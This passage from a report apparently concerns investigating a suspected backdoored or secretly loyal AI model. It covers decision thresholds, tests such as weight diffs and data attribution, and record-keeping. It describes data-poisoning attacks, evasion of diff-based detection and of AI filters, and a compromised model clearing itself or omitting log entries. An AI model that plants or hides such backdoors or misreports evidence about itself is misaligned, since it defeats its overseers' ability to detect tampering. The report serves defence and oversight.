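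### Short training in probability

The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead, recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. Some received less than an hour of training, which taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened before. Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock (2016) report that over four years the training consistently improved accuracy by 6% to 11%. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and a 70% forecast of something that happens scores 0.09. A 10% improvement would turn an average score of 0.20 into 0.18.

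That is a modest gain for very little effort, and it addresses a problem seen in the British trial, where ACH users neglected prior odds. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) argue in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* that agencies should bring forecasting methods and structured techniques closer together to improve judgements about the future.

It is uncertain how much of the gain would carry over to compromise cases. Tournament questions have precise wording and a closing date, so forecasters soon learn whether they were right and can adjust. Investigators may never learn whether a suspected model was compromised. The cases that are resolved will mostly be those in which someone found tampering, so investigators could overestimate how often their suspicions are correct. They also lack data on how often compromises have occurred, and they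 may face an opponent who plants misleading evidence, which few forecasting questions involve. A developer could provide some feedback by giving its investigators practice files, most from unaltered models and some from models that colleagues had secretly altered.

### AI systems as forecasters and investigators

On short-term questions, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as professionals. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (*p* = 0.935). Their lead was about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. The reported *p*-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so either team could be somewhat better. Four of the professionals each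 outscored every bot.

Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July 2026 on a different set of questions, comparing AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records. Parity here means that the two are statistically indistinguishable, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* by de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that short-term questions limit what anyone can conclude. It adds that professionals have led every Metaculus competition "by a large margin", though the last two seasons no longer support the claim about the margin. The objection about short-term questions applies even more strongly to compromise cases.

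Adding more bots did not help. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points. A developer would therefore do better to choose a few AI systems with good records than to average the answers of many.

There is less evidence on how well AI investigates other models, beyond the partial success of the agent in *AuditBench*. AI has one advantage over a human analyst, who cannot forget what she read first. A developer can give the same file to 20 fresh copies of a model, each with the evidence in a different order, and see whether the order changes the answer. It can run the same kind of test by swapping the names of the suspected principals. The copies would share the same blind spots, so their answers would not be independent, even if they all matched.

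The suspected model should not review the evidence about itself. A secretly loyal model may clear itself, and could do more damage by omitting an unfavorable log entry from a summary. Even an uncompromised model has no reliable knowledge of how it was trained, as suggested by Grok's accounts of its own instructions, which sound invented.

A different model trained on the same suspect data is hardly better. For example, a sound AI reviewer might flag 60% of compromised models and 10% of uncompromised ones. If it clears a model, the odds of compromise fall by more than half, because the likelihood ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.44. But if the reviewer was trained on the suspect data, any poison in that data might have an 80% chance of corrupting the reviewer too. If a corrupted reviewer always clears the model, the reviewer would clear 88% of compromised models (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.40) and 90%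 of uncompromised ones. The likelihood ratio would then be 0.98, so the reviewer's approval would be almost no evidence that the model is uncompromised.

A safer choice is an older model that finished training before the suspect data existed, or another developer's open-weight model, which the company can run without sending the file to anyone. Neither is certain to be independent, because two developers may have collected the same poisoned web pages. The company should first test the reviewer on files with known answers, and a person should read the original records behind any important finding.

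### The techniques compared

| Technique | Best evidence | Measured effect | Fit to a suspected compromise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assumptions check | Examples read by Artner and colleagues | No measurement of accuracy | Good, since it is cheap and may reveal a decisive check |
| Assigned devil's advocate | Experiment by Nemeth and colleagues | Fewer and poorer ideas than with sincere dissent | Limited, mainly for teams that all agree |
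| Sincere dissent | The same experiment | More and better ideas | Good, if the report records it |
| Premortem | Experiments on explaining events and evaluating plans | More reasons and lower confidence, accuracy unknown | Good for finding explanations, poor for setting probabilities |
| Flexible guided reasoning | Experiments by Stromer-Galley and colleagues | Higher-quality reasoning, accuracy unknown | Fair, if the form requires prior odds |
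| Bayesian network built by a group | Experiment by Korb and colleagues | 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations over individuals without the tool | Good for related signs, though most probabilities would be guesses |
| Probability training | Good Judgment Project | Brier scores 6% to 11% better | Fair, since feedback is scarce |
| AI forecasters | Comparison by Wilson | Statistical tie with professionals | Fair as an extra opinion, unsuitable if the AI shares the suspect data |

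## Deciding what to do while the question stays open

A company that cannot tell whether its model is compromised still has to decide whether to keep using it. Suppose that replacing the model would cost *C*, that a compromise would cause a further loss *L*, and that replacing the model now would prevent a share *s* of that loss. If the probability of compromise is *p*, replacing the model prevents an average loss of *p* × *L* × *s*. This is worth the cost if:

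*p* > *C* ÷ (*L* × *s*)

Suppose going back to the previous version costs $20 million and would prevent half of a $2 billion loss if the model is compromised. Going back is then worthwhile if the probability of compromise is above 2% ($20 million ÷ $1 billion). In the worked case, the probability is 4.6% if the signs are independent, so the company should go back. If a late repair could have caused both the odd access and the favouritism, the probability is about 1%, so the company should keep the model.

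Comparing old versions of the edited file would probably show whether there was a repair. Confirming a repair would lower the probability to about 0.2%, and ruling one out would raise it to about 9%. Suppose the company has allowed for a repair and plans to keep the model. There is about an 11% chance that the comparison will rule a repair out, in which case the company would gain an average of $70 million by going back (9% of $1 billion, minus the $20 million cost). The comparison is therefore worth more than $7 million, and it might take only an hour.

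Waiting also costs money. If the preventable $1 billion in damage would build up evenly over 200 days, each day of delay would cost $5 million with a compromised model, or $230,000 on average at a 4.6% probability of compromise. But an attacker might do all the damage tomorrow, which is a reason to restrict the riskiest uses while someone compares the files.

The loss is usually the hardest figure to estimate. If it ranges from $500 million to $8 billion, the threshold ranges from 8% down to 0.5%. The company should agree on the range before it hears the investigator's probability, or people who want to keep the model will be tempted to choose a low estimate.

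### Cheaper steps have lower thresholds

Replacing the model is only one option. The table applies the formula to six, with invented figures and the same $2 billion loss.

| Action | Cost | Loss prevented | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preserve all relevant records | $50,000 | $100 million, by making later action possible | 0.05% |
| Restrict high-stakes uses | $4 million | $800 million | 0.5% |
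| Tell the authorities in confidence | $1 million | $200 million | 0.5% |
| Return to the earlier version | $20 million | $1 billion | 2% |
| Tell all customers | $30 million | $600 million | 5% |
| Retrain from checked data | $120 million | $1.6 billion | 7.5% |

At 0.2% the company would only preserve records. At 1% it would also restrict uses and tell the authorities, and at 9% every action would pass its threshold.

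Each of these thresholds assumes the company takes only that action. Going back would prevent $1 billion of the loss, but if restricting high-stakes uses already prevents $800 million of that, going back as well prevents only another $200 million, and its threshold rises from 2% to 10%. At 4.6%, the company would do better to keep the restrictions and leave the model in place until it has compared the files.

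The company should preserve records first, because they may be lost within a day and the other steps can wait that long. The company should turn off automatic deletion and copy the logs, datasets and saved models to storage that nobody under suspicion can change. According to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has warned that information about the lead-up to an incident is easily lost or overwritten.

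Restricting high-stakes uses could mean keeping the model out of purchasing decisions and the training of its successor. A second AI system can monitor the remaining uses, but it may need to come from a separate source because it could be compromised too. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety classifier.

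Going back to an earlier version works only if the tampering happened after that version. Retraining can also fail because data that has been checked may still contain poison. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. Training the loyalty out of the existing model would be cheaper, but whether anyone can do that without knowing the trigger is still an open question.

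Reporting to the authorities may be compulsory. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises the EU's code of practice for AI, under which companies that sign must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A suspected compromise that has caused no harm may not count as a serious incident, so the company may have to decide whether to report it. The Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal thinks it is unclear whether that will hold in practice.

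Developers have sometimes acted before they were sure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company has treated models as dangerously capable when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. After an unreleased model reached external systems during a test, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards, as reported in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). These cases suggest that a developer will sometimes make large sacrifices before it has settled a question about safety, though neither involved suspected tampering.

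### Who bears the loss

A developer bears most of the loss from withdrawing its model but may bear little of the loss from leaving it in use. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a compromised coding assistant that inserts security flaws into American software for nine months before its developer finds out. Governments and businesses then have to rewrite years of software because they cannot tell which code is safe.

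If the developer would bear only 10% of the $2 billion loss, going back would save it $100 million and its own threshold would be 20%. The public's threshold is still 2%. At any probability between the two, including the 4.6% and 9% in the worked case, the developer would keep a model that the public would want it to withdraw. Reputation narrows this gap because customers may leave a company that hid a compromise, but only if they learn of it.

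Competition gives developers another reason to hesitate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused for safety while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a better argument against a long pause in development than against withdrawing one suspect model for a week. Competition still affects *s*, because withdrawal prevents less of the loss than it seems to if customers switch to a rival's model that is just as likely to be compromised.

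Regulators can err in the other direction. An official who would be blamed for missing a compromise, but not for an unnecessary withdrawal, has a threshold close to zero. Someone should therefore estimate the harm to everyone affected, including customers who depend on the model, from withdrawing it and from leaving it in use if it is compromised, and compare the resulting threshold with the company's own.

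### Choosing the next test

A test is worth running if its result could change the decision. Suppose an investigator wants to read the suspected engineer's messages for signs of hostility to the company, and would find some in 15% of guilty engineers and 10% of innocent ones. Finding hostility would be alarming, but it would raise a probability of 1% only to about 1.5%. Finding none would lower a probability of 4.6% only to about 4.4%. Neither result would move the probability across the 2% threshold, so the search would invade the engineer's privacy without changing the decision.

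The most useful tests are likely to give different results depending on which of the four explanations is correct. For a model that has started to favour one supplier, the results might be as follows.

| Test | Tampering | Theft only | Operational fault | Training artefact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compare versions of the edited file | Unapproved examples praising the supplier | No change | A bad repair or accidental copies | No relevant change |
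| Compare the models from before and after the access | Supplier's name stands out | Nothing relevant | Name stands out if the fault was in the data | Name stands out |
| Trace who wrote the favourable examples | One author, or several linked ones | No pattern | A recorded repair or automatic job | Many unconnected authors |
| Retrain without the suspect data | Favouritism disappears | Favouritism stays | Disappears if the fault was in that data | Stays if the cause is elsewhere |

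Comparing the files is the best way to tell the explanations apart, and it also takes the least effort. Comparing the models is more impressive but may not distinguish tampering from an accident of training.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested ways of comparing a fine-tuned model with the model it started from. They planted five backdoors in a small Qwen model. Their best method subtracts the old weights from the new, extracts the strongest patterns in the difference, and estimates which words each pattern makes the model more likely to produce. In 11 of 12 settings, the top ten words included one that named the hidden behaviour.

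The 11 out of 12 result is not a detection rate, because an auditor normally would not know which word to look for. In the worked case the investigator knows to look for the supplier's name, but that name could also rank highly if the engineer's repair had copied favourable reviews by accident. By training control models on the same prompts with normal answers, Petrowitsch and colleagues found that two of their apparent detections were false. An investigator should likewise train a control with only the suspect edits reversed.

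An attacker can also hide from this kind of comparison. When the backdoored models were trained to keep the telltale words improbable on ordinary prompts, methods that compare outputs or internal activity did much worse, while comparing weights still worked. Rearranging the model's internal units had the opposite effect. Using both kinds of method therefore makes sense, though an attacker might combine the two tricks.

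Tracing data to its author is easy if the company recorded who wrote each example. Otherwise, the investigator can use data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, and then trace the sources of the highest-ranked examples. These estimates are uncertain. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tests attribution on examples that researchers planted, because nobody knows the correct attributions for a real dataset. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting the examples.

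The choice of method can also bias the result. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. An investigator who tries five methods and reports the one that implicates her suspect makes the same mistake as one who searches 200 logs for a single alarm. She should choose the methods before she sees any names.

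The investigator can test directly whether the suspect data caused the favouritism by training several models with it and several without it. Suppose she trains five of each. If the data makes no difference, the chance that all five models trained with it will favour the supplier more than any of the others is 1 in 252. With three of each, it is 1 in 20. A clear difference would show that the data caused the favouritism, but she would still have to find out whether this was intended. If there is no difference, the suspect file is probably not the cause, but poisoned data elsewhere could be.

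At some point, no practical test will move the probability across a threshold. The company should then stop testing, keep the restrictions that the current probability justifies, and either set a date to reconsider or list the events that would reopen the case.

### Records that must already exist

All four tests need material that a company cannot create afterwards. For example, it cannot compare versions of a file if the storage system kept only the latest one. Searching the data for poison is a poor substitute. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. They calculate that even if a filter caught 99.9% of the poison, an attacker would need to poison only about 0.0003% of a very large training set.

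They propose several kinds of record:

- Datasets in write-once storage, with copies in different places and regular checks of their checksums. Changing a dataset would need more than one person's approval.
- A log of every filter and edit applied to the data, so that an investigator can see which step introduced a suspicious example.
- The origin of each example. For web pages this means the address and date, and for AI-written text it means the model that wrote it.
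- Signed copies of the model from each stage of training, with a note of the data, settings and test results for each.
- The name of whoever approved each release, and regular checks that the model in use matches the approved one.

A model trained on text written by another model can pick up that model's traits, even when the text has nothing to do with them. This effect, called subliminal learning, occurs only if both models come from the same base model, so an investigator can use a record of which model wrote each training example to see where it could have happened.

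AI agents now do much of this work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents write over 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and that agents at leading companies also generate and filter training data. People review less than 0.01% of what these agents do. An investigator could therefore blame someone who never saw the edit if the log records only the employee whose account started the agent. The log should also identify the model and keep the instructions it was given.

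Records are less useful in some situations, such as during training, when the weights change constantly and there is no fixed checksum to compare them with. Saving everything at every step would solve this, but Banerjee and Aarne expect it to require too much storage. They also concede that many of these measures would slow researchers down.

Forethought sorts companies by how much of this they do. Under its Plan C, a company only audits its trained models. Plan B adds protection against anyone swapping the model in use, and Plan A also adds a tamper-proof record of all training data. In January 2026 Forethought suspected that the leading companies were at Plan C. If so, an investigator could not be sure that the model she had audited was the one customers were using. Forethought considers Plan B temporary and thinks companies will probably reach Plan A before data poisoning can cause a catastrophe,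 because AI will speed up the engineering.

### What developers have promised

Anthropic has published the most specific plans. Its policy calls for logging all critical AI development and having AI systems search the logs for concerning behaviour by people or other AI systems. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target date of 1 January 2027 for this, though the policy describes such goals as "not hard commitments". The policy also recommends that, once AI can automate research, the whole industry adopt controls that apply to everyone, including chief executives.

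Anthropic's *Previous goals* explains that sophisticated attackers might one day alter the company's models after training. As part of its work on this threat, Anthropic began signing all text passed between its internal systems, which has so far exposed one rare and harmless fault. The company has also built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. The prototype would help an investigator rule out a swapped model, though not poisoned training.

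Anthropic has stopped routinely reviewing a sample of its post-training data and rewards for conflicts with its published principles for Claude, because the review found nothing that existing checks had missed. That result is reassuring only if the review would have caught a real problem. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known-bad examples to see whether filters catch them, and the same method could test whether a review like this one works.

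OpenAI's framework describes encryption, detailed logging and approval by several people for access to unreleased weights. It also commits the company to screening staff, monitoring for unusual activity and investigating the root cause of incidents. It lists training data among the assets OpenAI protects, but does not commit the company to keeping a complete record of what went into each model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out its protocols for severe risks. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reports that the new version adds security measures against insiders but still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

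These documents are weak evidence of what an investigator would find. A developer could find out with little effort by picking a random training example from last year and timing how long its staff take to establish who wrote it, who approved it and which models were trained on it.

### Treating suspects fairly

The probability that a particular person tampered with a model cannot be higher than the probability that anyone did. In the worked case, even if the signs are independent, there is at least a 95% chance that the owner of the account that wrote to the data at night did not tamper with the model. A 4.6% chance of tampering may be a good reason for the company to replace the model, but it is far too weak to justify dismissing an engineer.

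The company should therefore run two inquiries. One team asks whether the model is compromised and what to do about it. This team can act on a low probability because acting against a model doesn't harm anyone's career. A second team investigates a person only if the first finds a specific change that person could have made. The first team should see account numbers instead of names where possible. Otherwise it may start looking for proof against a particular person, as the FBI did with Brian Kelley.

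Precautions don't have to single anyone out. If 20 people can edit the data, the company can require a second approval for all their edits until the inquiry ends. It should apply any closer vetting to everyone in the same role. Anthropic once listed a trial of continuous vetting for high-risk jobs, with defined criteria, as a possible security project, but chose to start with others.

Secrecy is most useful before the company has copied the records, because a guilty employee could still delete them. Once it has a copy, the company can usually just ask the engineer what happened that night. An innocent engineer may remember the repair at once and say where the old file is. If the engineer is guilty and lies, the copy would contradict the story, and the engineer can no longer change it.

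Before the second team examines anyone, it should write down what would clear that person. In the worked case, this might be a backup that confirms the repair, proof that someone else was using the account, or a date showing that the edit came after training finished. The team should also discard any test that, like Kelley's lie-detector test, could count against the suspect but never in the suspect's favour.

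Another team should then review the original records before reading the first team's conclusion. Its members should not report to anyone under suspicion. This is hardest to arrange when the suspect is an executive, because senior leaders may be able to influence internal reviews, as Banerjee and Aarne warn. In that case, the board or an outside investigator would have to take over, with access to logs that the executive cannot edit.

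If the inquiry neither clears the engineer nor finds evidence of tampering, it should still end on a date set at the start. The file should record the matter as unresolved, and the engineer should get back any access that colleagues in the same job have. The company can keep the second approval for all 20 people for as long as it likes.
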